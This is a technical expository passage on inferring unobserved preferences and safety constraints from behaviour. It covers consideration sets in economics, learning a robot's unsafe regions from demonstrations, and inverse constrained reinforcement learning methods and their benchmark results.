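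| Menu | Choice | Considered, if salad is the favourite | Considered, if salad is the least favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, pie, salad | Soup | Soup and pie | All three |
| Soup, pie | Soup | Both | Both |
| Pie, salad | Pie | Pie | Both |
| Soup, salad | Salad | Both | Salad |

Soup ranks above pie in both explanations. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an observer who uses their reasoning and also links preferences into chains will find every preference that the choices can establish. The assumptions can also be tested, because a loop in the inferred preferences would violate them.

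A diner whose choices are more consistent reveals less about their preferences. If all the choices fit a single ranking, removing an unchosen dish never changes the choice, and the diner may have considered only the dish they ordered. The observer could then learn the ranking by assuming that the diner always considers at least two dishes, because the diner would have to consider both dishes in any pair and would choose the one they prefer.

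The assumption about attention is plausible for someone who reads only the first page of search results, since removing a result from page two doesn't change page one. It is less plausible when options compete for attention. Suppose a diner chooses soup from a full menu of soup, salad and pie, but when only two dishes are available, chooses salad over soup, pie over soup and salad over pie. Removing either the pie or the salad from the full menu changes the choice, so the method implies that soup is the favourite. Masatlioglu and colleagues explain this pattern by suggesting that the person searches harder when the decision is difficult, and so finds the soup only when deciding between pie and salad.

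But the diner may read only the first line of a long menu and all of a short one. If soup is on the first line, the diner makes the same choices even though soup is their least favourite dish. The test can't detect the error, because the inferred preferences don't form a loop. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that people may notice more products on a less crowded shelf, and that a menu can convey information about which options are worth considering.

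*Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (2012) makes the stronger assumption that a person has a fixed ranking of the options, notices each with its own fixed probability, and chooses the highest-ranked one they notice. If removing soup from the menu makes the person choose pie more often, soup must rank above pie. With choices from enough menus, an observer can work out both the ranking and the probabilities.

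### Bounds from insurance deductibles

Barseghyan and colleagues made a much weaker assumption and accepted a range of answers. They studied 111,890 households that first bought collision cover for a car from a large US insurer between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a deductible (the amount it would pay itself after an accident) of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. Policies with lower deductibles cost more, so the choice is evidence of how much a household would pay to avoid risk. But the researchers didn't know which deductibles an agent had quoted or which the household had considered.

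They assumed only that each household chose from at least three of the five. At most two better options can then be missing, so every household must have picked one of its three favourites. For any group K of deductibles, this means that

the share of households choosing from K ≤ the share with at least one of their three favourites in K.

The researchers kept every distribution of risk aversion, within a flexible family, that satisfied these inequalities. They didn't have to assume that cautious and bold households choose from similar sets of deductibles. If they had assumed only that each household's set contained at least one deductible, they would have ruled nothing out, for the same reason that a feasible region with a single point fits any costs.

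The results can be illustrated with a 10% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $100. At the average level of risk aversion, a household would pay between $62 and $307 on top of the $100 to avoid this risk. More specific assumptions narrowed the range to $115 to $117 in a model where all choice sets of the same size are equally likely, and to $211 to $216 in one where each deductible has its own chance of being in the set. The two narrower ranges don't overlap, so their precision comes largely from the assumptions.

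The popularity of the $200 deductible was the clearest sign of limited choice sets. Moving from $250 to $200 cost the same as moving from $200 to $100. Anyone willing to pay that price to lower the deductible by $50 should also be willing to pay it for another $100 reduction, so $200 was almost never the best option. Yet 15.2% of households chose it, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. Assuming also that the size of a household's choice set doesn't depend on its risk aversion, the researchers estimated that at least 76% of households chose from fewer than five deductibles.

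This figure doesn't separate deductibles that nobody quoted from ones the household ignored. It also assumes that households choose without error. When the researchers allowed for small random errors, about a tenth of the average price gap between neighbouring deductibles, the range for average risk aversion hardly changed. With errors of half the gap, the data were consistent with no household being risk averse.

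A later paper, *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023), develops a method that gives a single answer instead of a range. It applies the method to two lines of property insurance and to the effect of combining them.

### When different people see different menus

Knowing the menu isn't enough if the menu depends on what people like. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a food-delivery platform with a sushi restaurant and a pizzeria, where half the users prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. The platform adds an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers.

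Only 10% of users who see just the original two restaurants order from the original sushi place, compared with 90% of those who see all three. The expensive third restaurant has no effect on anyone's choice, although it appears to make the original sushi place more attractive. Wang proves that any choice data can come from people who have fixed rankings and consider every option they see, if the menus they see depend on their preferences.

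The analyst can still get bounds by counting how many people saw each menu. Half the users saw the longer menu, so 45% of all users saw that menu and ordered from the original sushi place. Another 5% ordered from the sushi place after seeing the shorter menu. All of these users prefer the sushi place to the pizzeria, and everyone else prefers the pizzeria, so exactly 50% would choose the sushi place if everyone saw the shorter menu. If everyone saw the longer menu, the share would be between 45% and 50%, because the 5% who never saw the expensive restaurant might have preferred it.

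### Questions that don't depend on the difference

An economist may not need to separate overlooked options from disliked ones to learn how a tax affects people. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, study how much money people would need to be as well off after a price change as before it. If the price change doesn't affect which options people consider, the distribution of these amounts depends only on how demand varies with prices and income.

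They explain that an overlooked option can be replaced by one that the person considers but ranks below every option they already considered. This changes neither the person's choices nor the compensation they need. For example, the United Kingdom began charging 20% tax on private-school fees in January 2025. An economist with good enough data on demand could estimate how much families lost without knowing which schools each family had considered. But the economist couldn't use the same data to estimate how much a family would gain from hearing about a school it had overlooked.

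If families stop considering schools when fees pass some threshold, the method gives only bounds, and the lower bound requires a limit on the number of families whose consideration sets changed.

Bhattacharya and Martin also criticize Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl's method of detecting inattention from how sales respond to prices. The method relies on the idea that, if people consider every option, a higher price for pie should affect soup sales as much as a higher price for soup affects pie sales. But the two effects can differ even when everyone considers both dishes, if people's choices depend on how much money they have left. The effects can also be equal when some people overlook a dish.

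An extreme price could separate the explanations. If the canteen paid diners so much to take the pie that almost everyone would prefer it, the share taking it would be close to the share who could get it and had noticed it. In the canteen table, that would be 100%, 50% or 40%. But such an offer would probably attract attention, and diners who had overlooked the pie might notice it.

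## Learning safe sets from demonstrations

Someone who demonstrates a route across a warehouse to a robot leaves most routes untried. The robot then has to work out which of those it must avoid, preferably without crashing. The observer has an advantage over an economist watching diners, because it can often calculate how much distance, time or energy each untried route would have taken. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses these calculations to learn from safe behaviour alone where a robot must not go.

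A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of a person or system carrying out a task within the unknown constraints. The *safe set* contains the states the robot may enter, and the *unsafe set* contains the rest. A state is often just a position, but it can also include speeds and joint angles.

### A detour as evidence

Suppose the direct route is 10 metres long, but the demonstrator drives 12 metres, going out to the left and back. The learner observes this route but not the obstacles. If the demonstrator took the shortest safe route, every route shorter than 12 metres must pass through at least one unsafe state. This rules out the direct route and any route round the right that is shorter than 12 metres. A 13-metre route may or may not be safe, because the demonstrator had no reason to take it either way.

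The same argument gave the outer bound on the workshop's region, since any plan that would have earned more had to be infeasible. But a trajectory passes through many states, and the learner can't tell from this argument which of them is unsafe. The learner also can't average two safe routes, as it could in a convex region, because the average of a route to the left of an obstacle and one to the right may go through the obstacle.

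The lower-cost trajectories must be ones the robot could have followed if the unknown constraint weren't there. They must have the same start and goal as the demonstration, and respect the robot's control limits and its *dynamics* (how its controls change its state). If a shortcut needs a sharper turn than the robot can make, the fact that the robot didn't take it isn't evidence of an obstacle.

### From cheaper trajectories to a map

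There are infinitely many lower-cost trajectories, so Chou and colleagues sample them with a method called *hit-and-run*, which treats each trajectory as a point. It starts from one point in the set of lower-cost trajectories, moves a random distance in a random direction without leaving the set, and repeats. In the long run, the samples cover the set evenly. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the set is an ellipsoid, and solving a quadratic equation gives the limits of each move, but more complicated robots need a slower search.

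The researchers then divide the space into cells z₁, …, z_G. Each cell has a variable O(zᵢ), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The integer program is to find values for which

the sum of O over the cells on each demonstration = 0,

the sum of O over the cells on each cheaper trajectory ≥ 1.

Suppose one trajectory with a lower objective value passes through cells A and B, another passes through B and C, and a demonstration passes through C. The demonstration shows that C is safe (O(C) = 0), so B must be unsafe (O(B) = 1) for the second trajectory to be unsafe. This also makes the first trajectory unsafe, so A could be either safe or unsafe.

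Usually many maps fit. To find the cells that are unsafe in all of them, the learner marks one cell at a time as safe and checks whether any map still fits. If none does, the cell is guaranteed to be unsafe as long as the assumptions hold. The learner can also choose the smoothest map that fits, which improved the results in the experiments but comes with no guarantee.

Long trajectories are weak evidence because they can cross many cells of unknown status. A lower-cost trajectory that crosses ten such cells rules out only the maps in which all ten are safe, which is one map in 1,024, while one that crosses a single such cell rules out half of the maps. The method therefore changes a short stretch of a demonstration at a time and keeps the rest, which is known to be safe. When costs add up along the route, lowering the cost of a stretch always lowers the cost of the whole trajectory.

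A small example shows how much the lower-cost trajectories help. A robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, some of which form a U-shaped obstacle. Before any demonstrations, about 34 million (2²⁵) maps are possible.

| Demonstrations | Maps that fit the demonstrations | Maps that also fit the cheaper trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

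The last three maps differ in only two cells. More demonstrations of this kind can't distinguish them, because no task has a trajectory with a lower objective value than the demonstrated one that passes through only one of those cells.

### What demonstrations can't reveal

Chou and colleagues proved a limit on what a learner can establish from any number of demonstrations without further assumptions. If the robot moves at most a distance Δx in each time step, every state that the learner can prove unsafe lies within Δx of the edge of the unsafe set. To prove that a state is unsafe, the learner has to find a trajectory through it that does better on the objective than the demonstration, and know that every other state on that trajectory is safe. These include the states just before and after it, so the unsafe state is at most one step away from a safe one. As the time steps get shorter, the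 region that the learner can prove unsafe shrinks to the boundary of the unsafe set.

Not knowing about the middle of an obstacle does little harm, because the robot can't get there without first landing in the obstacle's outer shell. But the learner often can't prove that the whole shell is unsafe. If the cost function is path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration has no shortcuts, so the learner learns little about long straight walls. If the robot can move in only a few ways, the learner also has fewer lower-cost trajectories to learn from.

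Demonstrations give no information about obstacles far from them. In the warehouse, every route shorter than 12 metres stays inside an ellipse around the start and the goal, which extends about 3.3 metres to either side of the direct route. None of those routes would reach a hole in the floor 4 metres to the right of the direct route, so the demonstrator would have driven the same way with or without the hole.

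The learner can sometimes get around this by describing the constraint in terms of something other than position. In one test, a simulated robot crossed hilly ground and would slip on slopes of 0.05 or more. The learner was given a map of the slopes but not the limit, and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. That limit applies everywhere on the map, however far from the demonstrated route.

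### Demonstrators who take the long way

People rarely drive the best possible route. Chou and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times the optimum, for a known δ. If a demonstration has cost c, only trajectories that cost less than c/(1 + δ) are certain to be unsafe. With δ = 0.1, the 12-metre detour rules out routes shorter than 10.9 metres. With δ = 0.2, it rules out only routes shorter than 10 metres, and no route is that short.

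A less strict version assigns each trajectory a probability of being unsafe. The researchers tested it on recordings of people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated any trajectory whose cost was below 90% of the demonstration's as certainly unsafe, and lowered the probability linearly to zero as the cost rose to 100%. If cost is path length and the demonstration is 12 metres long, an 11.4-metre route is unsafe with probability one half. The map's errors were larger than in any of their other experiments.

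Suppose the warehouse floor is empty, and the demonstrator drives 12 metres to avoid a harmless shadow. Even with an allowance of 10%, the learner infers that something blocks the direct route. A robot that then avoids that route will never collect evidence that it is clear. Another person might drive straight through, in which case the method discards the shorter trajectory that caused the conflict. But if every driver keeps an extra metre away from the shelves, the learned map will show all the shelves as too wide, and more demonstrations by the same drivers won't correct it.

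The controls can also lead a learner to infer obstacles that don't exist. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes people operating a robot with a joystick that switches between modes, which breaks their movements into segments. If such a joystick moves an arm along only one axis at a time, moving it 3 centimetres across and 4 centimetres up takes 7 centimetres of travel instead of 5. A learner that didn't account for the joystick would infer that something blocked the diagonal. Adding the joystick's limits to the known constraints would prevent this mistake.

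That paper treats shorter trajectories as improvements for the robot to try. Its robots finished tasks faster than robots trained with common imitation methods. The right way to interpret a demonstration depends on why the person took the longer path, which the trajectory alone doesn't show.

### Assuming a shape

A grid becomes too large as the number of dimensions grows. With ten intervals per dimension, a constraint on the position and orientation of a robot's hand needs a million cells. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) instead assume that the unsafe set has a known type of shape, such as a box, and infer the parameters that define it. Every demonstrated state must lie outside the shape, and each trajectory with a lower objective value than the demonstration must have at least one state inside it.

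Assuming that the unsafe set has a particular type of shape lets the learner extrapolate. For example, if the unsafe set is a single axis-aligned box and two of its corners are known to be unsafe, then everything in the smallest axis-aligned box containing those corners is also unsafe. A state is called guaranteed safe or guaranteed unsafe if every shape that fits the data classifies it that way.

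| Task | Unknown constraint | Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-joint arm | Position and tilt of the hand | 7, computed | Every guaranteed state classified correctly |
| Seven-joint arm | Position and tilt of the hand | 5, by a person in virtual reality | Close match, with the unsafe set slightly too large |
| Quadrotor drone | Rotation speeds | 2 | Exact recovery |
| Pushing a block | Position of the block | 2 | Every guaranteed state classified correctly |

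A neural network trained on the same safe and unsafe trajectories was less accurate overall than the new method and performed worst on the quadrotor and the block. It did about as well as the new method on a diagonal obstacle in two dimensions, where trajectories with lower objective values were plentiful and boxes fit the obstacle poorly. The new method also benefited from demonstrations chosen to be informative about the constraint.

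The guarantees can fail if the assumed shape is too simple. Suppose a robot moves along a rail with one obstacle at 3 metres and another at 7. The learner assumes that there is only one obstacle and has evidence that 3 metres is unsafe and 5 metres is safe. It would then certify everything beyond 5 metres as safe, including the second obstacle. This error is worse than inferring an obstacle that doesn't exist, because the robot may drive into the second obstacle.

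Chou and colleagues start with one box and add another only when the current number can't fit the data. For a U-shaped obstacle, which takes three boxes, the learner first used two and made the unsafe set too large. It added the third when two boxes could not fit a new demonstration. The researchers point out that data alone can't show that there are enough boxes, because the demonstrations may never touch part of the constraint. Using more boxes than necessary keeps the guarantees valid, but may leave very little of the space guaranteed safe or guaranteed unsafe.

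### Local optimality and uncertain costs

A demonstrator may take a sensible route without noticing a better one. Suppose the warehouse obstacle extends only a metre to the right of the direct route, so going round that side takes about 10.2 metres. If the demonstrator overlooks this route and drives 12 metres round the left, inferring that every shorter route is unsafe would wrongly rule out the route on the right.

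*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) avoids this by assuming only that no small feasible change to a demonstration would lower its cost. Such a demonstration satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, so the learner looks for constraints and Lagrange multipliers that make these conditions hold, again with 0-or-1 variables. It doesn't need to sample lower-cost trajectories. In the warehouse example, it would infer only that something touches the route where the route bends.

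This weaker assumption can't establish more than the stronger one could with every better trajectory available, and sometimes it establishes much less. In one of the paper's examples, the learner could prove a solid area unsafe under the stronger assumption but no area under the weaker one, because an obstacle as thin as a line could explain the same demonstrations. The learner can also still infer phantom obstacles. If a demonstrated path bends in empty space, cutting the corner slightly would shorten it, so the learner has to put an obstacle there.

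The method can also handle costs that are only partly known. How much it can learn depends less on the number of unknown cost parameters than on the behaviour they allow. When two unknown parameters could be negative, the demonstrator might have wanted to travel as far as possible, which would explain the detours without any obstacle, so the learner established nothing. It recovered the obstacle completely with 20 unknown parameters when all of them had to penalize distance.

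The main tests compared the new method with the 2019 method. In a robot bartender task, a person in virtual reality gave five demonstrations of an arm delivering drinks. The 15 unknown parameters described the furniture, the tilt of the glass and how close the arm could come to a customer. The new method recovered all the safe and unsafe sets in 17 seconds. The older method didn't identify the bar top and the cabinet as unsafe. It had to check 18 points on the arm for each state, which limited how many trajectories with a lower objective value it could use.

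In the other task, a quadrotor carried a delicate load between buildings. This task had 23 unknown parameters and six computed demonstrations. The new method had only a range for each weight in the cost, from 0.01 to 3, while the older one had the exact cost. The older method still did worse on the buildings and on most of the unsafe sets.

Some guarantees are weaker in the new method. If the demonstrations are only approximately optimal, the researchers can't guarantee that the certified sets are correct, because they don't know how excess cost relates to errors in the optimality conditions. The method also needs equations for the dynamics, whereas the sampling methods need only a simulator.

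### Planning with a stated probability of safety

The guaranteed safe set may be so small or disconnected that a robot confined to it can't reach the goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, by the same three researchers, instead assigns a probability to every possible constraint. It removes constraints that can't explain the demonstrations and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The planner then looks for a low-cost route that satisfies the constraints with probability at least 1 − ε.

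For example, suppose the demonstrations show that a shelf ends somewhere between 2 and 4 metres from a wall, with every position equally likely. A route 3.5 metres from the wall has a 75% chance of being safe, and a route at 4 metres is certainly safe but longer. If the robot takes the shorter route and senses the shelf on the way, it updates the probabilities and plans again.

| Test | Demonstrations | Measure | New planner | Alternatives |
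|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a load of unknown weight | 1 | Average constraint violations | 0.54 | 1.30 when enforcing a sample of possible constraints, 9.10 when ignoring the uncertainty |
| Arm moving round a shelf | 2 | Joint movement, in radians | 8.19 | 18.24 without demonstrations or assumed boxes, 143.31 when ignoring the uncertainty |
| Quadrotor in a maze | 5 | Control effort | 1.28 | 6.29 using only guaranteed safe routes, 5.51 when exploring optimistically |

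In the maze, the planner also avoided states from which a collision would be inevitable. In the shelf test, the arm hit a previously unknown box. No single box could explain both the collision and the demonstrations, so the method added a second one and found another route.

The stated probability is only as accurate as the initial probabilities and the assumed shape. In both quadrotor tests, the true constraints were drawn from the distribution the planner used, so the results don't show what happens when that distribution is wrong. For complicated constraints, the planner uses a finite sample of possibilities and so loses its exact guarantee.

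### Choosing demonstrations and learning the dynamics

By 2020, the researchers were planning to look for more informative demonstrations and to handle uncertain dynamics, and Glen Chou has since worked on both with other colleagues. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the learner chooses where each demonstration starts and ends. It finds the most uncertain part of the estimated boundary, then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest safe route between them should touch that part. In the warehouse, if it is uncertain how far the obstacle extends to the right, the learner could choose a trip between two points on either side of that end.

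With a simulated wheeled robot, the method correctly classified 99.6% to 100% of test points for three different obstacles, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% when starts and goals were chosen randomly. With a simulated quadrotor, it correctly classified 99.2%, compared with 94.2% for random choices.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the method on a real seven-joint arm and a physical obstacle. They report that it was more accurate there too, but give no percentage because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample. All the demonstrations minimized a known cost, so even the hardware test gives little evidence of how well the method works with overcautious people. The method would also sometimes propose a starting point with an estimated 30% chance of being safe, so a user would need to check it before putting a robot there.

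An inaccurate dynamics model can produce phantom obstacles, just as caution can. If the learner's model lets a car turn more sharply than the real car can, the learner will find shortcuts that the driver couldn't have taken and treat them as blocked. A simulator therefore helps only if it is accurate. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that turns plain-language instructions into robot control, also relies on simulation. It tries random control inputs, keeps the trajectories with a lower objective value than the demonstration, and looks for constraints that each of them breaks.

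Zhang and colleagues instead learn the dynamics from the demonstrations. They make small random changes to a short sequence of the expert's actions and use the learned model to predict the result. If the changed sequence has a higher predicted reward than the original, including an estimate of later reward, they train a neural network to mark it as unsafe. The estimate matters because a movement can earn a high reward for a few steps but leave the robot in a bad position.

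In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true unsafe areas averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for the best alternative, ICSDICE. The alternatives also had data from behaviour that might have been unsafe. In five harder simulated tasks, robots trained with the inferred constraints broke the true ones 35% to 97% less often than robots trained with ICSDICE, but they were still not completely safe. A four-legged robot called BlockedAnt broke its constraint in about 15 of every 1,000 time steps, down from 82. The learned dynamics are also least reliable away from the demonstrations, where the method needs them to find unsafe states.

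In a simpler test, the researchers knew the form of each constraint and estimated one number, its limit, from a single demonstration. They recovered a quadcopter's limit exactly and came within 0.02 of the true limit of −3 for a running robot. But for BlockedAnt, which had to stay at or above a position of −3, they inferred a limit of −2.05, which wrongly ruled out the safe positions between −3 and −2.05. Zhang and colleagues link this error to the demonstration, which satisfied the optimality conditions less closely than the others did.

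## Inferring constraints in reinforcement learning

Chou and colleagues mostly assumed that if a demonstrator passed up a better trajectory, that trajectory must be unsafe. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error to earn reward, usually assume only that a demonstrator chooses good trajectories most of the time and worse ones occasionally. Passing up a better trajectory is then only evidence of a constraint, and the evidence is stronger when the trajectory was much better than the one chosen.

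Their usual model is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. A *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each state. In *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, the observer knows the reward and has some demonstrations, but doesn't know which states or actions the demonstrator had to avoid. Researchers assume the reward is known because, as the two-action example showed, an active constraint prevents the observer from inferring part of an unknown reward.

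### How surprising a detour is

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a *maximum-entropy* model of the demonstrator. If the constraint C permits a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ), the demonstrator takes it with probability

P(τ) = e^(R(τ)) / Z(C),

where Z(C) is the sum of e^(R) over every trajectory that C permits. If C forbids τ, the probability is zero.

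Suppose a robot can cross a yard by a short route with a reward of −2 or a long route with a reward of −4. With no constraint, a demonstrator would take the long route on about 12% of trips. The observer sees ten trips, all by the long route, and considers several explanations:

| Explanation | Chance of the long route on each trip | Probability of ten long trips |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 12% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
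| Penalty of 2 on the short route | 50% | 0.001 |
| Penalty of 5 on the short route | 95% | 0.62 |
| Penalty of 10 on the short route | 99.97% | 0.997 |
| Short route forbidden | 100% | 1 |

The observer can safely reject the first explanation but can hardly tell the last two apart. The observer would need nearly 7,000 long trips before a ban explained the data even ten times as well as a penalty of 10.

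The difference between a penalty and a ban matters when conditions change. If a flood lowers the reward for the long route to −14, a robot with a penalty of 10 gets −12 from the short route and takes it on 88% of trips, while a robot with a ban never takes it. The owner would probably want the first robot's behavior if the short route crosses a flower bed, and the second's if it crosses a railway line. Watching the demonstrator during the flood would help, because ten more long trips would make a penalty of 10 very unlikely, though they would still fit a penalty of 100.

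The strength of the evidence also depends on how careful the observer thinks the demonstrator is. In the model, a less careful demonstrator is equivalent to one whose rewards are closer to zero. If the rewards were −0.2 and −0.4, an unconstrained demonstrator would take the long route on 45% of trips, so a single detour would be almost no evidence of a constraint.

### Forbidding as little as possible

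For N demonstrations, the likelihood is the product of their e^(R) values divided by Z(C)^N. The rewards of the demonstrated trajectories are fixed, so the observer can raise the likelihood only by forbidding other trajectories, which makes Z(C) smaller. Forbidding high-reward trajectories helps most, because they contribute most to the sum Z(C).

But forbidding any unused trajectory makes the demonstrations a little more likely. Suppose the yard also has a very long route with a reward of −9. Forbidding the short route raises the chance of the long route from 12% to 99.3%, and also forbidding the very long route raises it to 100%. Scobee and Sastry point out that an unrestricted search would therefore always forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do.

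They solve this by looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour well enough. Trying every combination would take too long, so they use a greedy algorithm. In each round, it forbids the state, action or feature (such as a type of ground) that rules out the most probability without ruling out any demonstration. It stops by the threshold rule that Shah and colleagues later used. In the yard, the first ban improves the average log-likelihood by 2.12 and the second by only 0.007, so at a threshold of 0.1 the algorithm forbids the short route and leaves the very long one open.

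Greedy selection doesn't always find the best combination of constraints, but after two rounds its constraints rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best pair would. This guarantee falls to about 63% after many rounds.

The first test used a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The algorithm found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because the goal was to the right along the bottom edge, so no demonstrator would have made that move even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm could match the data closely while inferring many constraints that didn't exist.

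The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. To learn the reward, the researchers first recorded people crossing the same space without the obstacle. When possible, this is a good way to separate preferences from constraints, because the observer can learn the preferences while the constraint is known to be absent. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three squares that were free.

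Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to satisfy the inferred constraints, so one careless demonstrator can prevent it from inferring a real constraint. If one of the 16 volunteers had stepped on the obstacle, the algorithm could not have marked that square as forbidden. Scobee and Sastry left this problem to future work.

The likelihood formula is also exact only when the result of each action is certain. If the wind sometimes pushes a robot onto a good path, the formula treats that luck as the robot's choice. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes later methods that model only the choice of action at each step. One forbids an action if its chance of leading to an unsafe state exceeds a threshold.

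### Learning the constraint with a neural network

Checking states one by one isn't possible when they are continuous, as for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of forbidden states with a neural network that gives each state and action a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two optimizations:

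1. Keep the constraint network fixed, and train a policy to earn as much reward as it can while mostly avoiding what the network forbids.
2. Keep the policy fixed, and adjust the network to give higher numbers to what the demonstrators did and lower numbers to what the policy did.

In the yard, the first policy would usually take the short route. The second step would then lower the numbers along that route, and the next policy would use it less. Once the policy behaves like the demonstrators, the two adjustments cancel out. An extra term in the objective penalizes low numbers to discourage the network from forbidding more than necessary. This term serves the same purpose as the smallest-set principle, though it doesn't guarantee the smallest set.

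In one test, an agent was supposed to drive clockwise around a track and earned a reward of 3 each time it drove onto a golden tile. An agent trained only on the reward moved back and forth on one tile. An agent that also had a constraint learned from demonstrations of proper laps drove around the track. Two other tests used simulated robots that could move backwards more easily than forwards but had to stay at or above a position of −3. The method matched the experts on all three tasks, and so did a variant of a popular imitation method.

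The researchers used each method to learn a constraint from a four-legged robot, then gave it to two other robots, a simple point-like one and the original with two legs disabled. With the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method, both performed as well as experts. With the constraint from the imitation method, both never broke the true limit but got less reward than robots trained without knowledge of it, apparently because the constraint forbade so much that they couldn't do their tasks. None of these methods guarantees transfer between robots, since *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) finds that learned constraints depend on how the robot moves.

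### The 2022 benchmark

Early papers each used their own test environments, which made their results hard to compare. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a shared set of tasks. Five used simulated robots with a limit on their position. Two used recordings of traffic on German highways. One of these had a speed limit of 40 metres per second, and the other had a minimum distance of 20 metres to other cars. Nobody knows the exact constraints that real drivers follow, so the researchers chose the limits and trained artificial experts to respect them.

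They used two measures: how often a policy broke the true constraint during a run, and how much reward it earned before doing so. They compared four methods. The adversarial method was the imitation variant from the earlier paper, and the classifier was trained to tell expert behaviour from the learner's. The maximum-entropy method came from Anwar and colleagues. The variational method, which was new, learned a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint. The percentages are violation rates:

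| Task | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational | Most reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% | Variational |
| Four-legged robot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | Variational |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% | Variational |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% | Maximum entropy |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% | Adversarial |
| Highway speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% | Maximum entropy |
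| Highway distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% | Variational |

No method was consistently best. The adversarial method had the lowest violation rate, or tied for it, on six of the seven tasks, but often by giving up a lot of reward. On the highway with a speed limit, it scored −19.3, while the other three scored between −0.9 and 1.0.

Liu and colleagues also added demonstrations that broke the constraints. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, but even its performance dropped sharply when 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. Moderate random noise in the robots' movements lowered the violation rates of some methods because it led them to learn stricter constraints.

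Both measures evaluate the learner's behaviour, not the inferred constraint. An inferred limit that is too strict, like the one Zhang and colleagues found for BlockedAnt, never causes a violation, and it reduces reward only slightly if the robot has no reason to go beyond it. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right constraint.

Several later methods deal with the uncertainty from having few demonstrations. The survey describes one that lets the user choose a confidence level and returns a constraint that should, with that confidence, be at least as strict as the true one. The method can also indicate when to stop collecting demonstrations.

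### Safe mixtures when the rewards are unknown

All of these methods require knowing what the demonstrators wanted. Lindner and colleagues avoid this requirement by using only the fact that the demonstrations were safe. This gives the inner bound described earlier, except that its points are policies instead of production plans.

Each policy has average totals, such as seconds per trip spent speeding or close to another car. Suppose one driver averages four seconds close to other cars and none speeding, and another averages no seconds close to other cars and two speeding. A third driver who tosses a coin before each trip to decide which of them to copy would average two seconds close and one speeding. If the constraints are limits on weighted sums of these averages, and the first two drivers satisfy them, the third does too.

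Choosing between two routes around an obstacle by coin toss avoids the problem with averaging them, because the agent never takes a path between them. A policy doesn't have to use a coin toss to count as safe. It only needs the same averages as some mixture, even if it behaves differently from every demonstrator. The method computes the faces of this convex safe set and passes them as constraints to a standard constrained learning algorithm, along with the reward for the new task.

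The method, called CoCoRL, was tested on a simulated four-way intersection. It learned from cars turning left and right, then had to drive straight on. It also learned among very defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both cases and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the safe set was sometimes so small that the algorithm couldn't find any policy inside it, and the car stopped before the intersection.

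The comparison methods used inverse reinforcement learning to turn the constraints into penalties. They usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and safe-distance rules when these conflicted with the reward. They broke the constraints much more often on new tasks, probably because the penalties were no longer the right size.

The safety guarantee depends on the list of averages. If the list leaves out something important, such as how close a car passes to cyclists, a new policy could match the demonstrators on every listed average and still be dangerous.

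Kim and colleagues criticize CoCoRL for making the learner replay old behaviour, which could be far from optimal on a new task. That seems a little harsh, since CoCoRL learned to drive straight on from examples of turning, but the learner can't go outside the range of averages it has seen. Their own approach uses more information, namely the reward for each task and a set of plausible constraints.

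Learning constraints from an expert can be described as a game between two players. One chooses a constraint that penalizes the learner's behaviour as much as possible compared with the expert's. The other chooses a policy for the learner that earns as much reward as possible under that constraint. If the true constraint is among the plausible ones, enough rounds of the game provably produce a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and is almost as safe. This holds even if the expert could have earned more.

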